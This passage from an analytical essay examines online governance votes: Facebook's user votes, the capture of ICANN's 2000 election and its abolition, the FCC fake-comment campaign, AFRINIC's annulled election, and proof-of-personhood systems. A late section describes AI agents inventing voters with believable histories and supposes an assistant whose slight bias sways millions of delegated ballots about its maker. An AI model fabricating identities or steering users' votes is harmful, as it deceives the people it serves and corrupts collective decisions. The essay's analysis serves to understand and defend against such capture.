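Facebook later tried user voting on a much larger scale. In February 2009 it changed its terms of service, users protested, and it withdrew the change. Facebook (2009) then promised users a vote on its main policies, but kept decisions about its products for itself. A vote would bind the company only if more than 30 per cent of active users (those who had visited the site in the past 30 days) took part. After the first vote, a proposal would go to a ballot only if more than 7,000 users commented on it. Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos found in *A Democracy called Facebook?* that only two of the next eleven proposals reached a ballot.

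The figures below for the first vote come from ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents*, and those for the second come from the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*. Those for the third come from *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012) by Elliot Schrage, who was Facebook's vice president for communications and public policy.

| | April 2009 | June 2012 | December 2012 |
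|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New principles and terms | Revised terms and data policy | Revised terms and data policy, including an end to user votes |
| Votes cast | More than 600,000 | 342,632 | 668,872 |
| Active users | 200 million | More than 900 million | More than 1 billion |
| Turnout | 0.3% | 0.04% | 0.06% |
| Votes needed to bind Facebook | About 60 million | About 270 million | About 318 million |
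| Result | 74% for the proposal | 87% against | 88% against |
| Facebook's decision | Adopted the proposal | Adopted the proposal | Adopted the proposal |

Voters agreed with Facebook in 2009 but opposed it twice in 2012, by about seven to one, and the 30 per cent rule let the company go ahead anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *What Facebook users need to know about the big vote* (2012) reports that the December ballot asked, "Which documents should govern the Facebook site?", and offered only the proposed documents and the existing ones. A user who liked the new message filters but wanted to keep the right to vote had to accept or reject all the changes together.

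These results don't prove that most users opposed the changes. If users were evenly split in December, opponents must have been about seven times as likely to vote as supporters. That is possible, because people content with the changes had little reason to vote.

It is also unclear whether the people who didn't vote had consented. Schrage wrote that Facebook had made substantial efforts to tell users about the December vote, through emails and their news feeds. Engelmann and colleagues analysed 5,269 comments from around that time and found many users complaining that nobody had told them. One had found Facebook's email in a spam folder, and another found the notice a day after voting closed. People who comment are self-selected too, so this doesn't show how many users missed the vote. Engelmann and colleagues also point to a 2010 experiment on 61 million Facebook users, in which messages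 on the site had a significant effect on turnout in the US congressional elections. Facebook therefore knew how to raise turnout, but it used nothing similar for its own votes.

Schrage (2012), in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*, explained that Facebook wanted to end voting because the 7,000-comment trigger rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality. He had a point, because campaigners had set up a website to reach the trigger and many users pasted in ready-made text. This was a reason to change the trigger, but Facebook abolished the vote as well.

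### What thresholds protect, and how they defeat a vote

Facebook set the participation threshold at 30 per cent because it didn't want a "vocal minority" to decide issues, a spokesman told Wong (2009) in *Digital Life*, a Chicago Tribune column. Participation thresholds do protect people who don't vote against capture by those who do. Without one, a well-organised group of a few hundred thousand people could have rewritten the rules for a billion.

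Wong calculated that at least 52.5 million people would have to vote, and suspected that Facebook was making sure it would never have to obey. The first vote reached about 1 per cent of the number required, and the last about 0.2 per cent. Facebook said in 2009 that it would consider lowering the threshold, as ABC News reported, but it was still applying 30 per cent in 2012 (Facebook 2012). As Facebook grew, the number of votes needed to win rose fivefold, while the number of comments needed to call a vote stayed at 7,000. eWeek's *Facebook to End User Voting on Privacy Policies* also noted this mismatch.

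Turnout thresholds can also reward opponents for not voting. Suppose a club of 1,000 members has a 30 per cent threshold, and 290 members support a proposal while 20 oppose it. If all 310 vote, turnout is 31 per cent and the proposal passes easily. If the 20 opponents stay away, turnout falls to 29 per cent and the proposal fails. One remedy is to apply the threshold only to the winning side's votes, for example by requiring 150 votes in favour. The proposal then passes whether or not its opponents vote.

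The effect of a turnout threshold also depends on what happens when a vote misses it. In the club, the old rules stay in force, but at Facebook the decision went back to the company, which could then adopt its own proposal. Low turnout therefore gave Facebook more freedom, and Facebook also ran the publicity. An AI company that offered its users a vote on these terms would give up very little control.

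Changing how votes count towards the threshold would not have saved Facebook's system, because the 589,141 people who voted for the existing documents in December 2012 were less than 0.06 per cent of active users. A fixed target, such as a million votes, would have been within reach, but an organised group could have reached it too. A percentage threshold also depends on its denominator, so whoever chooses the denominator can largely decide in advance whether the vote will count. ICANN's election would have passed a 30 per cent test among activated members in all five regions, but failed it among applicants. Among internet users, the same test would have required 112.5 million votes.

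## How organised blocs and false identities capture an open vote

When few people vote, an organised group can win by bringing its own voters. People call this capture, a word that covers three activities that need different evidence and remedies.

In ordinary mobilisation, a newspaper, a club or a political party urges people to register, and those who do so vote as they please. In directed voting, an employer or a government tells people who depend on it whom to vote for. Someone using false identities invents voters or casts votes in the names of real people without their permission.

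Mobilisation happens in public, so an investigator can find the adverts and articles and see registrations jump after they appear. Directed voting is harder to show, because the totals are the same whether voters obeyed an instruction or agreed with it. An investigator needs the instructions themselves, or staff who will describe them, and ideally some sign that the employer could check the ballots or punish people who refused. False identities are discovered when somebody tries to contact the supposed voters and finds that letters come back, hundreds of records share one address, or people say they never voted.

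Voting under a false identity is always fraud. Mobilising voters is normal in elections, but it can still lead to capture if only one interest has the resources to do it.

### The registration drives of 2000

The NGO and Academic ICANN Study gives ICANN's running totals of verified registrations in the last ten weeks before the deadline.

| Country | 22 May | 19 July | 26 July | 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
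| Japan | 338 | 20,261 | 33,227 | 38,931 |
| China | 41 | 71 | 28,732 | 33,670 |
| Taiwan | 18 | 71 | 10,780 | 9,193 |
| South Korea | 331 | 1,146 | 6,247 | 6,439 |
| Germany | 4,107 | 8,674 | 17,409 | 20,475 |
| United States | 6,915 | 12,115 | 18,012 | 19,501 |

Japan's drive began with a fear of losing influence, because many people thought the country would have no director if its only one, Jun Murai, resigned. Japan's domain registry proposed a campaign body, the Japan ICANN Forum, and served as its secretariat, according to JPNIC's *Japan ICANN Forum Report*. The Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications gave advice and strong support. The forum explained in Japanese how to register, and a banner on Yahoo Japan's home page linked to its site with a warning that Japan might end up with nobody on the board.

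The NGO and Academic ICANN Study also reports that many of the forum's member companies went beyond mobilising voters. They emailed their employees, first to encourage them to register and later to instruct them how to vote and for whom. The study's interim report, *The Public Voice, Legitimacy, and ICANN* (2001), adds that the forum wanted only one Japanese candidate on the ballot, to avoid splitting the vote. ICANN's nominating committee chose just one, Masanobu Katoh, whose *Statement of Qualifications and Experience* lists Fujitsu as his employer.

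The Carter Center reported that a Japanese corporation and certain government agencies "apparently did actually solicit registrations and votes" for a Japanese candidate. It got this second-hand from a Japanese NGO after the election. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study is a better source because two of the three people who wrote its Asian chapter worked at Japanese institutions. However, the chapter does not name the companies, quote the emails or estimate how many employees obeyed. Neither source describes an employer checking anyone's ballot.

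Asia-Pacific was also the only region where work was the most common place for members to say they had heard about the election. About 28 per cent of those who answered the question said so, compared with 18 per cent in Africa. That fits a campaign run through companies, but nearly half of the Asian members gave no answer. Those who heard about the election at work were also not necessarily following orders from their employers.

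Members of the forum said afterwards that they had done nothing wrong. They had read ICANN's rules beforehand and found nothing against the drive. Until recently, Japanese employers and unions had regularly told people how to vote in ordinary elections, and few people thought this was unfair. But at ICANN's Yokohama meeting, the Japanese civil society group JCA-NET called the drive a violation of democratic principles. It put up its own candidate, Yukika Matsumoto, who failed to get enough endorsements.

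Directed votes probably did not decide the seat. Katoh won 13,913 votes, and the other four candidates won 3,832 between them. He would still have had a majority without 10,000 of his votes, so employers would have had to direct nearly three-quarters of his votes to change the result, though nobody knows how many they did direct.

The drive had a clearer effect on who could stand. Under the 2 per cent rule, every 50 new members raised the number of endorsements required by one. Kuo-Wei Wu of Taiwan collected 765 endorsements and needed 768. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study could not explain the 768, because it counted 38,246 members, and 2 per cent of that is 765. ICANN probably used the count of 38,397 that it later published with the results, which gives 768. About 150 fewer members in Japan would have put Wu on the ballot.

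Registrations in China rose from 71 to 28,732 in a single week in July. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study attributed the rise to a campaign by the national domain registry that included a prize draw for a free computer. Computerworld's *ICANN closes off membership scramble* described the Chinese and Taiwanese drives as copies of Japan's. Few of the Chinese registrants went on to vote. The two Chinese candidates won 2,499 votes, so even if all of these came from China, only about 7 per cent of its registrants voted for a compatriot. The interim report suggested that people had registered in groups through organisations and so shared addresses, which reduced the number of valid members. This could mean that colleagues signed up together or that one person signed up many others. The final report omitted this explanation.

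The German drive looks most like ordinary mobilisation. McCullagh (2000), in *ICANN at-large members sorted by country, as of May 22*, attributed Germany's early lead to a registration campaign by the magazine *Der Spiegel*, and noted a similar effort by the Bertelsmann Foundation. Online groups such as the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, did much of the remaining recruitment. Three of the seven candidates on the European ballot were German, and they shared 81 per cent of the vote, so German voters evidently chose among them. In Japan, people who wanted a Japanese director could only vote for Katoh, so his landslide is not in itself evidence that anyone directed their votes.

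### Whether the result should have stood

The NGO and Academic ICANN Study called the problem of capture real but overstated. It found some evidence of national efforts to capture seats, but less evidence of corporate efforts. It argued that ICANN's elections could tolerate more manipulation than a government's because ICANN could not jail anyone or raise an army. It also pointed out that a handful of businesses helped choose some of the other directors, and few people in ICANN objected.

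This last comparison seems fair. The study's main remedy is less convincing. Besides a code of conduct for campaigns, it proposed more democracy, so that if one country ran a drive, others could respond with their own. This had just happened in Asia, where China and Taiwan responded to Japan's drive and Katoh still won easily. Many people in the region expected the next contest to be worse, with countries making deals to back a joint candidate.

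The ICANN At-Large Study Committee, by contrast, called voting by anyone with an email address "obviously open to national capture" and proposed an electorate of domain name holders who paid a fee. But it admitted that a group could still capture a region under this plan.

### The price of a seat

To be certain of winning a region, a group must outnumber all the other voters there. In Africa 130 people voted, so a group of 131 additional voters would have been guaranteed a majority.

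Nii Quaynor won with 67 votes, and the published percentages imply 33 for Alan Levin and 30 for Calvin Browne. Another 65 votes would have given Levin a majority on the first count, but a group willing to take a risk might have needed only five. Quaynor would then have had 67 votes out of 135, just short of a majority, and Browne would have dropped out. If all of Browne's supporters had ranked Levin second, Levin would have won by 68 to 67.

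Membership was free, so the main difficulty was finding 131 people with postal addresses in Africa. A $20 membership fee would have added a cost of $2,620.

The same calculation for all five regions gives 34,040 voters. If ICANN had filled the five seats from one worldwide ballot, and a majority could take them all, a group would have needed 34,036. Regional seats therefore barely change the number of voters needed to win every seat, but they require those voters to be spread across the regions. A Japanese company could have enrolled a million employees at home and still won only one seat. This protects well against a real bloc concentrated in one country, but less well against false identities, because whoever invents a voter can also choose the address, although in 2000 someone still had to collect ICANN's letters there.

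The drawback of regional seats is that regions with few voters are easy to capture. A group with 4,984 voters, suitably divided among Africa, Latin America and North America, could have won three of the five elected seats. In Asia-Pacific, it would have needed 17,746 voters to win one.

### The fake comments of 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules. The rules stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The FCC asked the public for comments and received more than 22 million. The New York Attorney General's *Fake Comments* (2021) found that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

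Both sides had produced fake comments. Broadband companies funded a campaign that spent $4.2 million and generated more than 8.5 million of them in favour of repeal. The campaign hired marketing firms to recruit real supporters with offers such as gift cards, but most of the firms used names and addresses they already had. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, though they had ignored warning signs. A 19-year-old student opposing repeal used software to submit more than 7.7 million comments from invented people.

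The industry paid about 50 cents for each fake comment, and the student paid almost nothing. At 50 cents each, a false identity for every vote in ICANN's election would have cost about $17,000.

This was a consultation, so the FCC had no duty to follow the majority, and it repealed the rules that December. The fake comments still did harm because they buried what real people had written. In *Filtering Out the Bots* (2018), Ryan Singel of Stanford identified about 800,000 comments that were not copies of a form letter and found that 99.7 per cent of them opposed repeal. That figure does not measure American opinion as a whole, but it shows a near-consensus among those who wrote their own comments, which the raw totals hid. The Attorney General's office did not publish the full story until 2021, even though it had legal powers to demand companies' records, which most organisers of online votes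 lack.

### AFRINIC's annulled election

AFRINIC, Africa's internet registry, hands out the addresses that computers on the continent need to connect to the internet. Its voting members are organisations, mostly internet providers. By 2025 it had no board or chief executive, and a receiver appointed by a court in Mauritius was running it. It had spent years in litigation over millions of addresses, mainly with a company called Cloud Innovation.

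The receiver organised a board election for June 2025. AFRINIC's bylaws let one person vote in person on behalf of up to five other members. But the election also accepted powers of attorney, documents that authorise one person to act for another, and didn't limit how many one person could use. ICANN's president complained to the receiver about the lack of a limit (Lindqvist, 2025, in *Concerning Allegations Regarding AFRINIC's Board of Directors' Election*). According to ISPA (2025), South Africa's association of internet providers, people arrived on 23 June with more than 800 powers of attorney. AFRINIC had fewer than 2,400 members, so these covered at least a third of the electorate. ISPA's *AFRINIC Crisis Update for Stakeholders* (2025) later said that one party claimed to represent nearly half.

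One member came to vote and learned that somebody had already voted in its name, using a power of attorney it had never given. Lindqvist had heard similar reports. Officials suspended the vote that afternoon, and the receiver annulled it two days later. AFRINIC's *Annulation of the 2025 Board Election Process* (2025) cited possible irregularities in voters' documents, and AFRINIC (2025) said in July that the police were investigating. These are allegations, and ISPA was not neutral, since it had objected to the election. But a rule that lets one person cast hundreds of votes is bad even if every document is genuine.

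AFRINIC knew who its members were, but there was a dispute about who could vote for them, so it banned proxies and powers of attorney in the new election. Each member had to name one voter, and AFRINIC notified all of that member's contacts so that they could object. It also planned to publish the full list of voters before the vote. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study had suggested publishing ICANN's list of voters in 2001 so that outsiders could spot false entries, though it raised privacy concerns. Those concerns matter less when the voters represent companies. AFRINIC has a board again, and its press release of November 2026 names the chair.

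### How proof of personhood works

A proof-of-personhood system tries to give each person exactly one credential without revealing who they are. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) sets out the two conditions. An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and nobody, including the issuer, should be able to link a person's activities on different services.

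Most designs work roughly like this:

1. The issuer checks that the applicant is a real person who has not enrolled before.
2. The applicant's phone creates a secret number and keeps it. The issuer adds a scrambled version to a public list.
3. To vote, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that it holds a secret matching some entry on the list, without showing which.
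4. The phone also combines the secret with the name of the vote to make a one-time code. If the same person votes twice, the same code appears twice and the system rejects the second ballot. A different vote gives a different code, so nobody can connect the two.

The mathematics in the last two steps is fairly mature. The first step is the difficult one, and issuers have tried three main ways of doing it.

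Some identity checks rely on government documents. India's Aadhaar system covers more than 1.3 billion people, and European Union law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. But a government that issues identities can also issue false ones, which is a serious weakness in a global vote that governments want to win. A person with two nationalities may also be able to get two credentials.

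Other systems identify people by their bodies. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, photographs people's irises and compares each newcomer with everybody already enrolled. It had verified about 12 million people by the spring of 2025. Wrongful rejections become more likely as the system grows. If two different people's scans match by mistake with probability p, a newcomer to a system of N people has a chance of about N × p of being wrongly turned away. With a billion people enrolled, p would have to be 1 in 100 billion to keep that chance to 1 per cent. Regulators have also objected. Spain ordered a halt to the scanning in 2024, and in 2025 Brazil barred World from paying people for scans and a Kenyan court ordered it to delete the data it had collected there. Letting Altman's project decide who may vote on what OpenAI does would also create an obvious conflict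 of interest.

The remaining approach is to have people vouch for others they know. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study considered a version of this in 2001 and noted that one person could create many false members who all vouched for each other. Vouching would also shut out newcomers whom nobody yet knew.

All three identity checks exclude people. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. Others have no smartphone, live far from a scanning site or have good reason not to give a government or company their biometric data. Many of these people live in the poorer countries that already had few voters in 2000, so a strict identity check could make small regions even easier for a bloc to capture.

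None of these systems can stop directed voting. The Japanese employees whose companies told them how to vote were real people, and each had one vote. A secret ballot helps because it keeps employers from finding out how employees voted and punishing them for it, but a manager can still watch someone vote online. Estonia lets online voters vote again and counts only the last ballot, so somebody under pressure can change the vote later in private. That does little for employees who obey out of loyalty or take their employer's word for it.

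### What AI agents change

An AI agent that can open accounts makes false identities easier to create and much harder to recognise. In 2017, investigators could look for repeated wording and comments that arrived in batches. An agent can give every invented person a different writing style and a believable history, and can answer follow-up emails as that person.

Software could write comments that passed as human before AI agents existed. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a language model far weaker than today's to write 1,001 comments for a federal consultation on healthcare in Idaho. They made up more than half of the comments it received, and people he tested did no better than guessing at telling them from human ones. Weiss then told the officials and withdrew the comments. The picture puzzles that websites use to keep out software no longer help much either. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*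 (2024), Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer describe software that solved every puzzle it was set by a widely used Google system.

Checks that require something physical are harder to defeat. Mailing a letter to each voter's address, which looked clumsy in 2000, still makes false votes more expensive, but it doesn't rule them out, because an agent can rent mailboxes or pay people to collect post. Instead of relying on volunteers, the organiser can also draw names at random from a list it already trusts, such as a register of addresses. An attacker then gains very little by inventing people, although bodies chosen by lot can be captured in other ways.

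Personhood credentials would not fully protect a vote from capture, because real people may hand their credentials to an agent and let it vote for them. This would be AFRINIC's problem with powers of attorney on a much larger scale. Millions of voters might ask the same assistant to read the proposals and fill in the ballot, and a slight bias in its advice could decide the result even if every voter were real. If the vote concerned the company that made the assistant, that company would influence a large share of the ballots.

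## Why ICANN abolished the elections and what replaced them

At its Cairo meeting in March 2000, ICANN's board agreed to study the whole idea of At Large membership before deciding on any further elections. In January 2001 it chose Carl Bildt, a former prime minister of Sweden, to lead the study committee. Its members included Charles Costello, who had observed the 2000 election for the Carter Center, and Esther Dyson, who as interim chairman had promised in 1998 that the appointed directors would not drop the members. Within two years, ICANN had set aside the committee's plan, rewritten its bylaws and ended the elections.

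### An electorate of domain name holders

In November 2001 the ICANN At-Large Study Committee proposed that users elect six of ICANN's nineteen directors, instead of the nine in the original plan. Voters would need to hold a domain name and pay an annual fee. The committee wanted to split Asia-Pacific in two, which would make six regions, and each region would elect one director for three years.

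The committee thought a vote open to anyone with an email address could not work. People change email addresses often, and an address reveals little about its owner, so ICANN had to check voters by post, which was expensive and unreliable in many countries. Domain name holders had already given their details to the company that registered the name, and most had paid it. They also had a direct stake in ICANN's rules. They numbered about 41 million, compared with some 400 million internet users.

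The committee also published some of the best evidence that the 2000 voter roll was unsound. Kent Crispin, who gave ICANN technical support during the election, said that 1,500 registrations had come from a single internet address, apparently in Japan. ICANN had no way to check them, so it accepted them all. They may have been real people, since a company's employees often share one address. The committee also quoted Toshimaru Ogura, who had written about the Japanese campaign. He described an internal document that set Hitachi a quota of 1,500 registrations, three from each office or section, but nobody showed that the two figures were connected.

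Requiring a domain name would have solved only part of this problem, because a company can own thousands of names and list a different employee as the contact for each. The committee acknowledged the risk but was "working on the assumption" that organisations would not try it. That assumption seems optimistic given the 2000 election.

Some people warned the committee that the other directors could abolish the six user seats. With six elected directors, the 13 others would have had just enough votes for the two-thirds majority needed to amend the bylaws. Seven elected directors could have blocked the change. The committee recommended requiring a supermajority for changes to the At-Large structure, and said that changes should have the elected directors' support. The board never put this safeguard in place.

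### The case for keeping the vote open

Three months earlier, the NGO and Academic ICANN Study had reached a different conclusion from the same election. It recommended opening membership to anyone who registered online and confirmed a postal address. Members would elect at least as many directors as the Supporting Organizations, which elected nine. Its main reason was that ICANN's rules could affect everyone who used the internet, including the great majority who had never bought a domain name.

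The study's members thought that ICANN could fix many of the failures of 2000, such as the overloaded server, with more time and money. They conceded that ICANN had little chance of stopping people from registering twice, because no worldwide system for checking identity existed. They also wanted a secretariat and an elected council for ICANN's members, who in 2000 had nowhere to discuss its business and nothing to do once they had voted.

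In its *Statement On ICANN Studies* (2001), the Markle Foundation, which had funded the NGO and academic study, welcomed that study's agreement with the Bildt committee that ICANN made policy and needed to represent the public. The two groups disagreed about who should vote. The Bildt committee gave a lot of weight to what ICANN's existing constituencies would accept, and it found little support among them for an open vote. Their views were a realistic guide to what the board might pass, but a poor test of fairness, because these constituencies already chose nine directors and stood to lose influence to anyone users elected.

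### Stuart Lynn's case against elections

Stuart Lynn, who had been ICANN's president for about a year, rejected both plans. He presented his argument to the board at a February 2002 retreat, and ICANN published it as "The Case for Reform" in its *President's Report* (2002).

Lynn's main concern was that ICANN might collapse. Most of the organisations that ran the root servers, and most of the 243 registries for country endings such as .uk, had not signed an agreement with ICANN. He thought only governments could get many of them to sign, so he proposed a board of fifteen trustees. Governments would choose five, a nominating committee five, and the other five would hold seats because of their jobs in ICANN. He called the first ten "At Large" trustees, although users would not have voted for any of them.

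Lynn gave six main reasons for ending the elections. One was that there was no global list of voters and no consistent way to verify people's identities. The doubts about ICANN's own list had shown this to be true, but it was a weaker objection to the Bildt plan, which would have started from records that domain name companies already kept. Lynn's main response to that plan was that if such a distinguished committee could not produce a consensus, there probably wasn't one.

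Lynn also objected that the 34,035 voters had selected themselves, writing of "a few thousands of self-selected voters scattered around the world". But the rest of ICANN was self-selected too. Lynn himself complained that most businesses stayed away from ICANN and that special interests were overrepresented as a result. He wanted to redesign the bodies where businesses and engineers took part, but end the elections altogether.

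Lynn cited people's fears of fraud and capture, but no proven case of either. Those fears were reasonable, given the 1,500 unchecked registrations and the instructions that Japanese companies gave their employees. They were a good reason not to repeat the same election, but they did less to justify never holding a better one. Lynn also worried that voters might be swayed by things unrelated to the domain name system, and the appeals to national pride in 2000 support that worry.

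ICANN was short of money, so the cost of the election was a real difficulty. Mike Roberts, Lynn's predecessor, estimated that it had cost $350,000, or $10.28 per vote, including about $150,000 for the letters with members' PINs. The estimate left out ICANN's overheads and several hundred hours of free professional work, and Roberts thought it was 25 to 50 per cent below the full cost, which would put the total between $470,000 and $700,000. Even so, ICANN could have raised the money. Charging each of the 41 million domain name holders two cents would have brought in $820,000. In the autumn of 2000, ICANN also collected $50,000 from each of 47 applicants for new domain endings, and seven of those fees would have matched the recorded cost of the election. ICANN needed the fees to assess the applications, but they show that it could raise large sums when it chose to.

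Lynn called the various ideas for an At Large membership the "single largest distraction" from ICANN's work. Arguing over them had taken a lot of time, but much of that was because ICANN kept changing its plans. A second election under settled rules might have taken much less time.

Finally, Lynn argued that governments were the "best legitimated representatives" of the public. This argument is strong for democracies, because a government that has won millions of votes can speak for its citizens with far more authority than a director who won 67. But many governments have never won a free election, and only three months earlier the Bildt committee had considered and rejected letting governments represent users. The 2000 election gives another reason for doubt. A Japanese ministry had supported Japan's registration drive, and if national campaigns like this were a danger to ICANN, letting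 governments fill five seats directly was unlikely to reduce it.

### How the elections ended

ICANN invited comments on Lynn's plan before its board met in Accra, Ghana, in March 2002. *Public Participation in ICANN*, a study by Palfrey, Chen and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Center, counted 46 comments against the plan and none in favour. Many commenters wrote that governments did not represent internet users. On 14 March the board went ahead with the reform anyway, but promised that the committee in charge of it would consider the comments.

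That committee published its *Blueprint for Reform* on 20 June, and the board adopted it in Bucharest later that month. The board dropped both the elections and Lynn's proposal for trustees chosen by governments. A nominating committee would choose the largest group of directors, and users would get an advisory committee instead of a vote. Dyson, who had made the 1998 promise, helped to design the advisory committee.

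ICANN asked for comments on the details of the advisory committee and received four, two of which complained that users would have no real power. The board adopted the new bylaws at its Shanghai meeting that autumn, and according to Palfrey, the elected directors' terms ended on 15 December 2002. Those directors could stay on a transition board until ICANN had filled the new seats, but voters would not choose their successors.

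### What the elected directors could do

The five elected directors had the same legal powers as the other fourteen. They could speak, propose motions and vote, but when the full board was present, they needed the votes of at least five other directors to pass anything.

The elected directors disagreed openly more often than their colleagues. The Berkman Center's *The Board Votes* covers 723 resolutions that ICANN passed before June 2003, 597 with no votes against. Three of the five elected directors voted against at least one resolution, compared with seven of the 37 other people who had sat on the board. All of these votes were on the losing side, because the study includes only resolutions that passed. It therefore can't show whether the elected directors changed any proposal before a vote or helped to stop one.

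Karl Auerbach, the director for North America, got further in court. California law gives every director of a nonprofit an "absolute right" to inspect and copy its records at any reasonable time. Auerbach asked to see ICANN's. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2002), a civil liberties group whose lawyers represented him, ICANN's management delayed for nine months. It then offered him access if he signed a policy that let ICANN decide what he could see and copy. The board had never approved this policy.

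Auerbach sued ICANN on 18 March 2002, four days after the Accra meeting. Auerbach (2002) wrote that managers could not dictate how a director exercises independent judgement. ICANN called his allegations "off target".

In July a Los Angeles judge, Dzintra Janavs, ruled largely in his favour. The tentative ruling, which EFF (2002) excerpted, rested on the statute about directors' rights. Government Technology reported that ICANN had to send him its non-confidential electronic documents within days and let him inspect its paper records. He did not get the right to make copies, and he had to give ten days' notice before releasing anything marked confidential so that ICANN could ask a court to stop him.

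The case shows that even one hostile director can be useful to the public, because a director has legal rights that an adviser or commenter lacks. But those rights can be slow to enforce. By the time Auerbach won, he had less than five months of his term left.

### Did the board remove its opponents?

Many critics thought ICANN's directors had ended the elections to protect themselves. Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, made a similar accusation even before the winners took their seats. ICANN had left four user seats out of the election, and he called the appointed directors who kept those seats "board squatters". "They promised us nine," he said in The Harvard Crimson's *Wilson's Tenure at ICANN Criticized* (2000). "They took that away, and now they've entrenched themselves." He wanted ICANN to hold another election for the four seats.

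A good deal of evidence supports this view. Auerbach and Andy Mueller-Maguhn, the director for Europe, had both been outspoken opponents of ICANN's management before they won. Most of the directors who voted to end the elections had never stood in one. The board had appointed its first directors in 1998 expecting them to leave within a year or two, but three of them stayed until June 2003.

The timing fits that explanation less well. In March 2000, seven months before anyone knew who would win, the board had already made further elections conditional on a study. Only two of the five winners were known as strong critics, and one of the other three, Masanobu Katoh, the director for Asia-Pacific, worked for Fujitsu. The reform also cut the Supporting Organizations' seats from nine to six. If the board had only wanted to get rid of Auerbach and Mueller-Maguhn, it could have done so with much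 less upheaval.

ICANN most likely abolished the elections because most of its board had never been keen on them, and the results gave the board no reason to change its mind. Fraud, cost and low participation explain why ICANN could not easily repeat the 2000 election, but not why it abolished the vote when two separate studies had set out how to continue. The directors' own interests and Lynn's fear that ICANN would fail probably both played a part, but the record doesn't show which mattered more.

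### Five seats out of nineteen

Palfrey gave a different explanation, which does not depend on anyone's motives. He thought electing five of nineteen directors could never have made ICANN legitimate. He described ICANN as a "semidemocracy", a term political scientists use for a system in which a ruling group keeps control but allows others some freedom.

Palfrey argued that this arrangement had the drawbacks of an election without its main benefit. If an organised interest captured the other fourteen directors, users could not vote them out, even if every user agreed. Sensible people would eventually notice that their votes changed nothing and stop voting, and the remaining voters might then elect candidates from the fringes. He also feared that the elections would mainly placate ICANN's critics by giving them seats without power.

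Palfrey was right that users could not remove most of the board, but this does not settle whether ICANN should have had more elected directors or fewer. Froomkin wanted to add four elected seats to the existing five, while Palfrey wanted ICANN to leave such experiments to another institution. Palfrey's prediction that voters would lose interest is plausible, but ICANN never held the second election that would have tested it.

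A minority of seats can also be worth having. In Germany, employees of many medium-sized companies elect a third of the supervisory board, which gives them information and a chance to argue before decisions are final. Auerbach's lawsuit got him some of the same benefits. But German law guarantees the employees' seats, whereas ICANN's other directors could abolish the users' seats by themselves.

Hans Klein, a political scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought the 2000 vote had worked well enough to be worth improving. The Carter Center's verdict supports him on the voting itself, but Palfrey was right that five directors could decide little. The two points are compatible, and ICANN could have acted on both by holding a better election for more seats.

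### Did ICANN listen to comments instead?

Lynn promised that users could still take part in ICANN's work without a vote. ICANN's website already invited them to post on its public forums, and Palfrey, Chen and colleagues studied whether these posts made any difference.

Researchers collected about 100,000 messages from ICANN's forums and mailing lists, covering late 1998 to July 2003, and chose four decisions that had attracted public interest. They read every comment on a decision if there were fewer than 400, and a random sample if there were more. They marked each comment as for, against or off topic, brought in a second reader when the meaning was unclear, and compared the totals with what the board did. The table gives some of the results. The .coop figures come from a reply to the study.

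| Proposal | Comments for | Comments against | What the board did |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ending .coop | 305 | 1 | Approved it |
| New ending .law | 158 | 1 | Did not approve it |
| New ending .biz, run by JV Team | 1 | 4 | Approved it |
| Waiting list for expired names (sample) | 23 | 205 | Approved it |
| Internet Society to run .org | 4 | 2 | Chose it |
| A rival bid to run .org | 18 | 0 | Did not choose it |
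| Lynn's reform plan | 0 | 46 | Adopted a modified version |

Palfrey and colleagues found no strong relationship between the comments and the board's decisions. The advice of ICANN's staff, its Supporting Organizations and its consultants predicted those decisions better. The researchers did not claim that the board had decided wrongly, and they warned that they could not measure how much users influenced the Supporting Organizations.

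Andrew McLaughlin, ICANN's chief policy officer during the 2000 election, replied in *The Virtues of Deliberative Policymaking* (2003) that they had looked in the wrong place. He argued that ICANN was trying to reach agreement among informed people through discussion, most of which took place in the Supporting Organizations. He said the forums were meant to collect facts and arguments, not to count votes, so one persuasive message could matter more than a hundred copies of a slogan.

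He also pointed out that anyone could post several times under different names. The .coop proposal received 305 favourable comments because cooperatives had asked their members to write in. Three of the four decisions concerned particular applications, so people with money at stake had an obvious reason to flood the forum. The study's own data support him here. One per cent of the forum's users wrote 35 per cent of its messages, and on one open mailing list 19 people wrote just over half.

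McLaughlin is right that a count of comments is a poor measure of public opinion, for the same reasons that a small self-selected vote is. He is less convincing about whether ICANN listened to its own experts. The waiting list was a plan by VeriSign, which ran .com, to let people reserve a domain name in case its owner gave it up. The council of the Supporting Organization for domain names studied the plan and recommended in July 2002 that the board reject it. The board approved it a month later by eleven votes to two, with two abstentions, so in this case the channel McLaughlin thought users should rely on worked no better than the forum.

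His defence also has little bearing on Lynn's reform, which was not a contest between applicants. Palfrey and colleagues credit the comments with some changes to that plan, including a greater role for the public in the nominating committee. But almost everyone who commented wanted to keep some form of representative democracy, and the board did not.

### What users have now

The reform left ICANN with fifteen voting directors. According to ICANN's record of the new bylaws, the nominating committee chose eight, the Supporting Organizations chose six, and ICANN's president held the last seat. Users got the At-Large Advisory Committee, which could advise the board and send a non-voting representative to board meetings. They also got five places on the nominating committee.

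In 2010 ICANN added a voting seat chosen by the At-Large community, and it has had sixteen voting directors since then. ICANN's *Board of Directors* lists them and four nonvoting liaisons. Users therefore went from five of nineteen seats to none, and then to one of sixteen.

Ordinary users do not vote for that director. Most who take part do so by joining a local group, such as a consumer association or a computer club. The local groups belong to five regional organisations, and each of these sends two people to the advisory committee. The nominating committee chooses the other five members. These fifteen people and the heads of the five regional organisations then elect the director.

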